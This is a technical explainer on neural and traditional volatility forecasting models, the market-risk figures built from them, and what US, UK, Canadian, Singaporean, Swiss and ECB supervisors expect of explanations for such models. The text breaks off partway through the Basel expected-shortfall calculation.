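# Explaining Neural Volatility and Market-Risk Forecasts: Methods, Tests and What Supervisors Expect

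## Volatility forecasts, market-risk numbers and explanations after the fact

Volatility is the size of typical price moves in a financial asset. Practitioners usually quote it as the annualised standard deviation of returns, in percent. A share index with a volatility of 16% moves by about 1% on an ordinary day, because a year has some 252 trading days and the square root of 252 is close to 16. Banks forecast volatility to estimate how much their trading positions could lose. They use the estimate to set limits on traders and, where a supervisor allows it, to calculate the capital they must hold. Some forecasters now use neural networks, which chain together many simple calculations. A network often has thousands of fitted numbers, and these have no meaning individually. People who rely on such a forecast have therefore turned to software that computes an explanation of it afterwards.

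### Measuring volatility

Nobody observes volatility directly. A single day's return is a poor guide to it, since an index can swing violently and still close where it opened. Gunnarsson, Isern and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of realized volatility and implied volatility indices*, a review of 32 forecasting studies, describe realised volatility as the most accepted stand-in. It comes from price moves within the day. Kılıç (2026), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, cuts the day into five-minute intervals, squares the logarithmic return $r_s$ in each and adds up the squares:

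$$RV_t=\sum_{s=1}^{n} r_s^2, \qquad y_t = 100\sqrt{252 \times RV_t}$$

The sum $RV_t$ is the realised variance of day $t$, and $y_t$ is that day's realised volatility in percent a year. Kılıç omits the factor 252 and works in percent a day. Five-minute intervals are a compromise, because shorter ones give more observations but also pick up noise from trading mechanics, such as the gap between buying and selling prices.

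### Why yesterday is informative

Volatility forecasting depends on the tendency of volatility to cluster. Benoit Mandelbrot observed in the 1960s that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) reports that one day's return is almost useless for predicting the next day's, because arbitrageurs trade predictable patterns away. The absolute size of a return, however, is positively correlated with the size of later returns, at lags from a few minutes to several weeks, and the correlation fades slowly.

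Economists disagree about what causes volatility clustering. *News-driven Expectations and Volatility Clustering* (2023) traces it to long-run investors whose valuations follow the news. It objects that many rival models assume sophisticated, computer-run trading, although researchers had already found clustering in the 1960s. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) argues, by contrast, that markets must generate much of their own volatility through leverage, thin liquidity and herding, because many large moves have no identifiable public news behind them. Cont's survey includes models in which traders switch between betting on fundamental value and chasing trends, and *Limit Order Books* (2010) adds another proposed cause, the splitting of large orders into small ones.

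A forecasting model can use the pattern without settling any of this, and the same limit applies to explanations of its forecasts. If a tool attributes today's high forecast to yesterday's volatility, it has identified an input the model relied on, but it hasn't explained why the market was in turmoil yesterday.

### From past data to a forecast

GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which Tim Bollerslev developed in 1986 from an earlier model by Robert Engle, needs only a series of returns, usually daily. Its standard form updates the variance, which is the square of volatility, once a day:

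$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + a\,r_t^2 + b\,\sigma_t^2$$

In a GARCH(1,1) model, the forecast of tomorrow's variance is a constant plus $a$ times today's squared return plus $b$ times today's variance. A large move in either direction raises the forecast, and the effect lasts longer the closer $a+b$ is to 1. Cont reports that estimates on stocks and indices usually put $a+b$ very close to 1. Even so, the effect decays exponentially in the model, while in market data it decays more like a power law. Gunnarsson and colleagues note another weakness, which is that a model that relies on squared returns adapts only gradually when volatility jumps.

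The HAR model (heterogeneous autoregressive model), which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009, starts from realised volatility instead. It is a linear regression on three averages:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\bar y_t^{(1)} + \beta_5\,\bar y_t^{(5)} + \beta_{22}\,\bar y_t^{(22)} + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Here $\bar y_t^{(w)}$ is the average realised volatility over the last $w$ trading days, so the three inputs cover the latest day, week and month. The horizon $h$ is the number of days ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Corsi was inspired by the idea that market participants have different time horizons. Gunnarsson and colleagues note that the equation has no true long memory, but it reproduces the slow fading well enough to be the usual benchmark.

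Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=1.6$, $\beta_1=0.4$, $\beta_5=0.3$ and $\beta_{22}=0.2$. If volatility has been 16% every day for the past month, the one-day forecast is also 16%. If the latest day was 30%, the weekly average is 22% and the monthly average is 17%, the forecast is 1.6 + 12.0 + 6.6 + 3.4 = 23.6%. Even in this simple model, $\beta_1$ understates the effect of the latest day, because that day also enters the weekly and monthly averages. If it had been ten points lower, the forecast would have been about 4.7 points lower, rather than the 4 points that $\beta_1$ alone implies.

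An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a history one day at a time and carries a running summary forward. The summary is a list of numbers $c_t$, which the network revises each day:

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\tilde c_t$ is the new material from day $t$. The three "gates" $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old summary the network keeps, how much new material it adds, and how much it passes on as $h_t$. After the last day, a final layer converts $h_t$ into the forecast.

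An LSTM's gates depend on the data, so what happens on Wednesday can change how much of a volatile Tuesday the network retains. This makes the network more flexible than the HAR model, which gives Tuesday the same weight whatever happened on Wednesday, but it leaves no fixed coefficient for the reader to look up. Extra inputs make the forecasts harder to explain, and 22 of the 32 studies in the review by Gunnarsson and colleagues used outside data, such as economic indicators or internet search trends. Kılıç averages the forecasts of several networks that start from different random values, since the same design and data can produce different models. Gunnarsson and colleagues credit the LSTM's memory for its good results in their sample, though researchers dispute how far such networks beat simpler models.

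### From a forecast to a loss figure

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the global standard for bank capital (RWA are risk-weighted assets), defines it as a "worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. That wording is easy to misread, since worse losses do occur and VaR gives no indication of their size. Expected shortfall (ES) fills the gap: it is the average of the losses beyond VaR. For a position that moves one for one with an index whose average daily return is near zero, the step from volatility takes one line:

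$$\text{VaR} = q\,\hat\sigma, \qquad \text{ES} = e\,\hat\sigma$$

The forecast $\hat\sigma$ is now in percent a day. The multiplier $q$ is the loss, in units of volatility, that marks the edge of the chosen tail, and $e$ is the average loss beyond that edge. If returns were normally distributed, $q$ would be 2.33 for VaR at 99%, and $e$ would be 2.34 for ES at 97.5%, the level in the capital rules that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes. With these multipliers, the forecast of 23.6% a year, or 1.49% a day, gives a VaR of 3.46% of the position and an ES of 3.48%.

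Extreme losses occur more often than a normal distribution predicts, so Kılıç takes the multipliers from past returns, using filtered historical simulation. This method divides each past return by the volatility forecast for that day, multiplies the results by today's forecast, and takes the loss figure from the tail of the resulting distribution. If a network supplies $\hat\sigma$, it supplies only one of the two factors in the loss figure, and the other is the multiplier.

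A backtest compares past volatility forecasts with realised volatility, and past VaR forecasts with the bank's profit and loss. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* compares a one-day 99% VaR with results over about 250 trading days and counts the days on which the loss exceeded VaR, called exceptions. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone. If exceptions are independent, even a perfectly accurate model will produce five or more by chance in about one year out of nine.

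The count also ignores when exceptions occur. Four exceptions in one week suggest that the forecast reacted too slowly, and Kılıç adds a statistical test that can detect such clustering. A count cannot show which input caused a poor forecast, but the same Basel chapter requires the bank to document an explanation for every exception.

### What counts as an explanation

Authorities want models to be "explainable" but do not agree on what the word means. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the BIS, collect the definitions:

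- US regulatory agencies jointly define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs.
- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, asks how far bank staff can reasonably understand the model's processes and outcomes.
- The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.
- The International Association of Insurance Supervisors looks for understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how a system reaches its decisions or predictions.
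- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts the people whom an outcome affects first and wants them to have easy-to-understand information about it.

The FSI paper defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand its inner workings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the two words nearly the other way round, so a bank that promises "explainability" should say which meaning it intends. The FSI's definitions are more useful for volatility models because they match what the tools can do. A chart can show which inputs raised an LSTM's forecast without making its gates any easier to understand. The distinction is not completely sharp, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that a supervisor's verdict may be "yes, to a certain extent".

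An interpretable model, such as the HAR model or a small decision tree, is simple enough to understand from its own structure. In the example above, the HAR forecast is 7.6 points above its calm-market level of 16%, and the coefficients divide this excess exactly into 5.6 points from the latest day, 1.8 from the week and 0.2 from the month. A post-hoc explanation is computed from a finished model, whatever its structure. The best-known tools are SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the known faults of such explanations, and there is no accepted measure of whether one is correct.

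The division of the 7.6 points is a local explanation, which accounts for one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over the full range of its inputs. The two are nearly the same for the HAR model, because its coefficients are the same every day, but they can differ for a neural network. A network might raise its forecast by 0.4 points for each extra point of volatility in a calm market and by 0.8 points in a panic, so a hundred accurate local explanations from calm days would not reveal its response in a panic.

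### Who needs an explanation, and for what decision

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers, such as rejected loan applicants. A volatility forecast has no equivalent customer, and the people who need to know why today's number is high mostly work inside the bank.

A trader is often the first to need an explanation of a forecast. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* requires every desk to have defined trading limits and the bank to prepare daily reports of breaches. Suppose a desk holds €100 million of an index under a VaR limit of €3 million. With a volatility forecast of 16%, its VaR is €2.3 million. If the forecast rises to 23.6%, its VaR rises to €3.5 million, and the desk breaches its limit without making a trade. The trader must then decide whether to sell, hedge or contest the figure,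 and a local explanation can inform that decision. If most of the rise comes from one day's reading, and that reading rests on a faulty price, the trader has grounds to contest the figure. It is harder to contest if the rise built up over the week.

The risk manager has to answer the trader's questions. Under the general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, an independent risk control unit reports daily on how the desk's risk compares with its limits. Its staff decide whether to enforce a limit, escalate the breach or distrust the number. They also run the backtests, so they will usually have to explain exceptions, which means working out why a forecast was too low.

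Validators decide whether the bank should use the model and under what restrictions. The Basel provisions require them to work in a unit separate from the developers and to validate each model at least once a year. They must establish that the model is conceptually sound and that its assumptions do not understate risk. For this they need a global explanation of the model, especially of how it behaves in conditions that are rare in the data.

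Board members and senior managers decide how much risk the bank carries, and the provisions require that the managers who review the daily reports have the authority to cut positions. They need an explanation they can follow of what is driving the risk figure and when to stop relying on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a chart of sixty attributions would be too much for a board.

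The supervisor decides whether the bank may use the model to calculate capital, and can later withdraw permission. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most existing requirements do not distinguish between the different audiences for an explanation. But they report that FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. FINMA's reviews covered what drives an application and how it behaves under different conditions.

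## What general model-risk guidance asks

Model-risk guidance covers the models a bank uses in its business, including those that don't affect its capital. A volatility network used only to set traders' limits is therefore covered. A network that feeds a capital calculation must also meet stricter rules. Authorities in the US, the UK, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland have published texts relevant to such networks, but none of these texts prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method of explanation. They differ in which banks and models they cover, and in who should receive the explanation.

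### The US guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, their model-risk guidance for US banks, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually cited by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 26-2. The OCC announced the same guidance in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit a smaller bank with many complex models.

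The law firm Davis Polk says SR 11-7 was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. SR 26-2 gives banks more discretion. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing depend on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of "model" to "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic such as a spreadsheet calculation. An LSTM clearly qualifies. The HAR model's status is less clear, because it is a statistical regression but fits in one row of a spreadsheet. A bank that decides HAR is too simple to count should still document it, because it is the obvious benchmark for the network.

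SR 26-2 ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and the agencies generally regard models that manage financial risk, or help to meet regulatory requirements, as riskier than others. A model also has an inherent risk, which grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. A neural network therefore carries more inherent risk than a HAR model doing the same job, although the two are equally material. Banks should also consider their models together. If one volatility forecast feeds trading limits, hedges and margin calls, an error in it will affect all three.

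#### Conceptual soundness

Validation begins with conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For the HAR model of the previous section, a validator can do much of this on paper. The three slopes, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to 0.9. Because the total is below 1, the effect of a shock dies away and the forecast drifts back towards a fixed level:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(\beta_1+\beta_5+\beta_{22})}=\frac{1.6}{1-0.9}=16\%$$

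The validator can compare that level with the index's history and judge whether volatility returns to it too quickly or too slowly. The validator cannot do the same calculation with the thousands of fitted parameters in an LSTM.

The agencies acknowledge this difficulty, writing that for some models other assessments may be more practical than a review of the theory, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Because the two are joined by "or", a bank could validate a network through benchmarking alone, without computing attributions, and still follow the guidance.

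Using only benchmarking or only an interpretability measure would be a weak validation for a material model, because the two answer different questions. Suppose the HAR forecast is 23.6% and the network's forecast for the same day is 29%. Benchmarking reveals the 5.4-point gap, but it cannot show whether the network has learned something real about runs of turbulent days or is reacting to a faulty input. An interpretability measure can point to the input responsible, though not establish that 29% is the better forecast. SR 26-2 defines neither term and sets no standard for how closely a network should agree with its benchmark or how accurate an interpretability measure should be.

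#### Outcomes analysis and effective challenge

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards, and a backtest is one form of it. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, and if errors keep exceeding them, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Monitoring continues after approval because markets change. A network that forecast well through three calm years may still respond badly to a crash, so outcomes analysis cannot replace a review of the model's design.

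"Effective challenge" is critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. Under SR 26-2, they should have expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. Anyone challenging a volatility network has to understand both markets and neural networks. They need standing when, for example, they find that the network reacts too slowly to a sudden fall in prices, but the desk that benefits from looser limits wants to keep using it. The agencies put more weight on the rigour of the review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, whereas the Basel provisions on capital models require a separate validation unit.

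The developers usually choose the explanation method and its settings, so a challenger who receives only their finished charts depends on those choices. The challenger's independence is more useful if they can query the network and recompute the explanations.

Validation normally comes before first use. SR 26-2 allows an exception for urgent business needs, but the bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. The exception could easily apply in a crisis, when a bank wants to retrain its network on the latest data and use it the next morning.

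#### How much force the guidance has

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk, which Davis Polk calls a backstop. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. A bank that sets limits with a neural network can therefore expect questions about it, even though it has no fixed list of requirements to satisfy.

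### Volatility networks and the AI exclusion

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces new material such as text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. It applies the guidance to all other AI models, so the guidance covers an LSTM that a bank trains on market data to output one volatility figure.

Pretrained time-series models are harder to classify. A developer trains such a model on a large collection of series from many fields, and a bank can then apply it to its own data with little or no further training. Chronos, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, converts past values into tokens, as a language model does with pieces of words, and samples possible future values one after another. Its mechanism is generative, but it is also a statistical method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which is close to the agencies'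 own definition of a model. Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's bulletin defines "generative", so the classification is unclear under both.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence, adopted after an executive order. The framework confirms that Bulletin 2026-13 covers non-generative, non-agentic models. It also includes a lexicon, which a bank should consult before it classes a pretrained model. A definition there would carry limited weight, because the framework is for examiners and, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), creates no new expectations for banks. The summary lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying the risk of a particular use, alongside autonomy, reversibility and financial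 impact.

The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves. For a pretrained volatility model, however, the classification may make little practical difference. SR 26-2 leaves controls for excluded tools to the bank's own governance, and the OCC's framework suggests that banks could rank uses by their consequences rather than technical sophistication. A bank that sets trading limits with such a model has good reason to validate it fully under either classification.

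The more practical obstacle is that someone else built the model. SR 26-2 applies its principles to vendor products even when the vendor withholds code, data or methodology, and it describes understanding a model's design and development data as sound practice. The data are especially important for a pretrained model, because if its training data included the years on which the bank tests it, the test will overstate its performance.

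### The UK, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland

The main UK text is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. The PRA applies them to firms with permission to use internal models for credit, market or counterparty risk. This scope is narrower than the one it consulted on, and the accompanying policy statement, *PS6/23* (2023), records the change. The principles apply to all of these firms' models, so a bank with permission only for its credit models must also apply them to a volatility network on its trading floor.

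SS1/23 treats explainability mainly as part of a model's complexity. A firm sorts its models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and for newer techniques it may consider how interpretable and explainable the model is. A network that is hard to explain can therefore end up in a higher tier and receive more scrutiny, but the principles do not forbid its use. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, so a pretrained time-series model raises no question of scope in the UK.

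British firms seem content with the principles but less so with how validators apply them. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that participants in the PRA's roundtables in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) adds that traditional validation methods and cautious risk functions were slowing AI adoption, and that firms called for updated expectations on testing and outcomes. In the US, the sentence in SR 26-2 about interpretability measures and benchmarking partly addresses that complaint. In the UK, an April 2026 letter from the Bank of England says that explainability is on the agenda of the AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and private firms.

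Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, the 2017 version applies to deposit-taking institutions. The new guideline is broader than its British and American counterparts. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions rate each model's risk and adjust the depth of documentation, review and monitoring to the rating. Explainability is one of the factors to consider during development and review.

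In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would cover financial institutions generally. Firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, then apply controls in proportion, including controls on explainability. MAS proposed a transition period of twelve months from the date of the final guidelines. Its earlier 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency provide that people affected by an automated decision can ask which data the firm used and how the data influenced the outcome. This has little bearing on a volatility forecast, which is not a decision about an individual.

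In Guidance 08/2024, published in December 2024, Switzerland's FINMA describes what it found in its supervision and the measures it considers useful. These include an inventory of AI applications, documentation, testing and review by people independent of the developers. FINMA counts employees among the people to whom a firm must justify its decisions, such as a trader whose position has exceeded a limit because of a network's output.

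| Authority | What the bank should be able to explain | To whom | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | The model's design or, where that is impractical, its behaviour; its limitations | Validators and users of the output | April 2026 |
| PRA | How the model works, its assumptions and its limitations | Independent validators, and the managers accountable for model risk | In effect since 17 May 2024 |
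| OSFI | The model's rationale, its limitations and its results, in proportion to its risk | Reviewers and approvers within the institution | In effect from 1 May 2027 |
| MAS | How the AI reaches its outputs, in proportion to its impact | Users and overseers of the AI, and affected customers | Proposed November 2025 |
| FINMA | What drives the results, and how they behave under different conditions | Clients, investors, employees, auditors and FINMA | December 2024 |

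### What firms use in practice

Official surveys give some idea of how firms have filled the gap the guidance leaves. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, survey firms about AI every two years. The third edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms were already using AI, and about four in five of these used some explainability method. The most common was feature importance, a global explanation that ranks inputs by how much the model relies on them overall, followed by SHAP.

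These answers are self-reported and cover every use of AI, from fraud detection to customer service. They show that SHAP is familiar to many British firms and their validators, which may make it easier to present. They don't show that SHAP explains volatility forecasts correctly.

The fourth survey appeared in November 2026, and press coverage has concentrated on suppliers and AI agents. At UK financial firms, 53% of the most important systems rely on outside AI (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. Only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough. Even so, reliance on assurances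 falls well short of the understanding of vendor models that SR 26-2 describes as sound practice.

Supervisors have begun to look for their own tools. In 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, announced Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA. The project aims to build a prototype that lets supervisors examine financial firms' AI models without relying wholly on the firms' own accounts. The announcement gave no results, so it does not help in choosing between methods.

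### Two networks, two levels of scrutiny

The same network can require much more work in one use than in another. Suppose first that a bank uses the network's forecasts to measure each desk's VaR against its limit. One desk holds €100 million of a share index and has a limit of €4 million. With the HAR forecast of 23.6%, its VaR is about €3.5 million, within the limit. With the network's forecast of 29%, its VaR is about €4.3 million, so the choice of model alone forces the desk to sell or hedge about €6 million of the position.

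Under SR 26-2 this network is material because it is used to manage a financial risk and its output affects large positions. The bank should validate it before use and monitor it afterwards. Benchmarking against the HAR model takes little enough computation to run daily, and a gap of 5.4 points is a sensible trigger for an attribution. The validator also needs a global explanation, since the limits matter most when volatility is high. Traders and risk managers should know the network's limitations, particularly the conditions in which its forecasts have been poor.

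A British bank with permission to use any internal model would apply SS1/23 to the network, and would probably place it in a high tier because of its complexity and what depends on it. From May 2027, E-23 will require a Canadian bank to give the network a risk rating and a review that matches the rating. A bank in Switzerland should be able to tell the trader what drove the forecast.

Now suppose that an analyst quotes the same forecast in a weekly research note and that no position or limit depends on it. Exposure is low, and the bank doesn't use the forecast for regulatory purposes or to manage its own risk. Under SR 26-2, the bank may therefore deem the model immaterial. It then only needs to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. SS1/23 and E-23 also permit lighter treatment, but the bank should still keep a record of the model.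 None of these texts calls for an attribution with every issue of the note.

FINMA's approach could lead to a somewhat different result. The readers of a research note may be clients or investors, and if the bank recommends a trade based on the forecast, it may have to justify the recommendation to them. It would then need to explain briefly what drove the forecast, even though none of its own money is at risk.

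The light treatment also applies only while the forecast's use stays the same. If a trader starts using the published figure to size the desk's hedges, the network becomes material even though its code has not changed. SR 26-2 calls for further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, and the simplest way to notice such a change is to keep a record of who receives the forecast.

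## What a bank must show to use such a model for capital

A bank can use a volatility network to set trading limits without its supervisor's permission. It needs that permission to calculate capital with the network, and can lose it if the model later fails set tests. The rules are stricter for capital because a model that understates risk also lowers the capital a bank must hold, so the bank benefits from the error until losses occur. The Basel Committee was already wary of opaque models in 2001, when it was preparing to let banks use their own credit-risk estimates. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote its warning that a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence" in the results.

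The most detailed expectations for machine learning in capital models come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The Basel market-risk standard adds numerical tests for every internal model, whether or not it uses a neural network.

### The ECB guide to internal models

In a press release of 28 July, the ECB (2025) announced a revised guide to internal models with a new section on machine learning. The section is meant to ensure that machine-learning models are "adequately explainable" and perform well enough to justify their complexity. Cornaglia's *The evolving European credit risk regulatory landscape after CRR3* (2026) describes the section as the first time the ECB has accepted that banks might use machine learning in these models. Cornaglia works at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues,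 has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. The ECB updated the guide again in June 2026, but according to a note by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), the update only removed material on one credit-risk estimate and left the machine-learning expectations in place.

In the guide's opening paragraphs, the ECB (2025) says that it is setting out its own understanding of existing law and how it intends to apply that law, and that the guide should not be read as going further. Cornaglia therefore overstates the guide's legal force in calling its machine-learning requirements "binding". A bank could argue that it meets the law in some other way, but it would have to make that argument to the ECB, which decides on its application.

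The ECB's definition of machine learning covers models with many parameters, highly non-linear behaviour or a need for large amounts of data. An LSTM clearly meets this definition, but the HAR model almost certainly does not, because *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) confirms that generalised linear regression models are exempt from the guide's stricter expectations. A bank that replaces HAR with an LSTM therefore takes on all the work described below, and the network's forecasts have to be good enough to justify it.

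#### Performance, complexity and economic rationale

The fullest summary of the section is in *Argo Collection* (2025), a journal published by the risk consultancy iason. The ECB expects a bank to justify any increase in complexity by the improvement in performance it brings. It sets no minimum improvement, so the bank has to argue that the gain is large enough.

Suppose that over a test year the HAR forecast misses realised volatility by 3.0 points on average and the network misses it by 2.8, an error about 7% smaller. If the network gained all of this on calm days and did worse than HAR on the ten most turbulent ones, the average would be a poor argument for using the network to calculate capital. Validators should therefore look beyond the average. According to iason, the ECB wants them to pay particular attention to data that the developers did not use in training, including data from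 a later period. They should also check how much the results depend on the settings the developers chose and on the randomness of training. If retraining with a different random seed changes a forecast from 29% to 25%, an average gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence that the network is better.

The bank must also give an economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs. Yesterday's volatility is easy to justify because volatility clusters. An internet search trend is harder to justify, since it may improve the fit only because it happened to rise before the one or two crises in the training data. If the bank cannot explain why the trend should work again, it has no good reason to keep it. Before training, the bank should check the input data for missing values and sources of bias.

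#### Contributions of the risk drivers

When a model is hard to explain because of its complexity, the ECB expects the bank to quantify how much each risk driver contributes, both globally and locally. For the volatility network, the local explanation could divide the gap between today's 29% forecast and a calm-market forecast among the inputs. The global explanation could use curves to show how the forecast responds to the latest day's volatility in calm and turbulent markets. SR 26-2 would let a US bank rely on benchmarking instead.

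Under the guide, the bank chooses its own explanation tool, such as SHAP or LIME, and records its selection criteria, the tool's limitations and the people for whom the results are relevant. Management Solutions adds that the bank must clearly document any explanation tool that is itself a model. LIME is an example, because it fits a small regression around each case.

Validators must then use the tools, for which iason lists three purposes: to find the circumstances in which the model does not work, to trace the causes of a decline in its performance, and to explain why its estimates differed from actual outcomes. The third resembles the Basel requirement to document an explanation for every backtesting exception. At least once a year, validators must also analyse the explanation tools, such as a SHAP library, and judge whether they are adequate and appropriate. The ECB sets no pass mark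 for this review.

#### Records and model changes

The bank must keep enough records for someone else to rebuild the model. iason's list includes all parameters and settings, the random seeds and, where relevant, the order of the training data. For an averaged forecast like Kılıç's, the bank needs the seed of every network. The ECB also regards version control as good practice. If a trader disputes a VaR figure from March, the risk manager can then rerun the network as it stood in March.

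A bank needs permission to move for the first time from a mainly traditional model to one built mainly on machine learning, because this counts as a material change. It may not split a material change into smaller ones to avoid that classification. For market risk, the bank's policy must also distinguish changes to the machine-learning technique from ordinary maintenance. Retraining could count as either. A monthly refit with the same design and settings looks like maintenance, while a refit that also adds a layer or an input looks like a change.

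The ECB has further expectations for "dynamic" models, which update themselves as new data arrive. The bank must justify the approach, monitor how the model evolves and assess whether updates could alter its logic in unwanted ways. Its systems must prevent material changes, and smaller changes that require advance notification, from taking effect automatically. They must also detect when a run of minor updates adds up to a material change. Suppose a network retrains every night and each update lowers VaR by 0.2%. After 60 trading days VaR is 11% lower, even though no single update looks important. A sensible control would compare each new version with both the previous night's version and the one the supervisor approved.

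These rules also limit what a bank can do in a crisis. SR 26-2 allows urgent use of a model before validation is complete, but a bank under ECB supervision that retrains its capital model overnight cannot use the new version the next morning if the update is material.

Developers, validators, auditors, model users, senior managers and the board all need to know enough about machine learning to carry out their responsibilities. For a highly complex or dynamic model, internal audit should plan an in-depth review every year.

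#### How far the section reaches into market risk

The section was written with credit risk in mind. Most of the capital is held against credit risk, which made up about 83% of large banks' €7.5 trillion of risk-weighted exposures in June 2024, according to the ECB's press release. According to iason, the legal basis is specific to credit risk, and the ECB extended the principles to market risk "where feasible". The articles of EU law that iason cites for the three uses of explanation tools all come from the rules on internal credit ratings.

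Some provisions have no market-risk equivalent. Those on human overrides concern a loan officer who changes a borrower's rating, and one test for a material change is whether the ranking of exposures has shifted significantly. Most of the others also apply to market risk. The ECB (2025) states in its FAQ that the section applies to all risk types and focuses on governance, data, mathematical methods, explainability and model use. Management Solutions specifically extends the expectations on IT infrastructure to market risk.

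Apart from its credit-risk articles, EU law requires market-risk models to be conceptually sound, and a bank would struggle to show this for a network whose main drivers it cannot identify. The bank would therefore probably gain little by objecting that a particular expectation is based on a credit-risk article.

### The capital figure and the Basel tests

#### Where a volatility forecast enters

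Under the new Basel market-risk standard, often called the fundamental review of the trading book, capital depends on expected shortfall at 97.5%. The bank must calculate it for a period of severe stress: the twelve months, in a history that reaches back at least to 2007, in which its current portfolio would have lost most. Long histories do not exist for every risk factor, meaning every market price or rate that affects the portfolio. The bank therefore calculates the stressed figure with a reduced set of factors and scales it up:

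$$\text{ES}=\text{ES}_{R,S}\times\max\left(\frac{\text{ES}_{F,C}}{\text{ES}_{R,C}},\,1\right)$$

Here $R$ and $F$ are the reduced and full sets of risk factors, and $S$ and $C$ are the stress and current periods. The ratio shows how much risk the reduced set leaves out.

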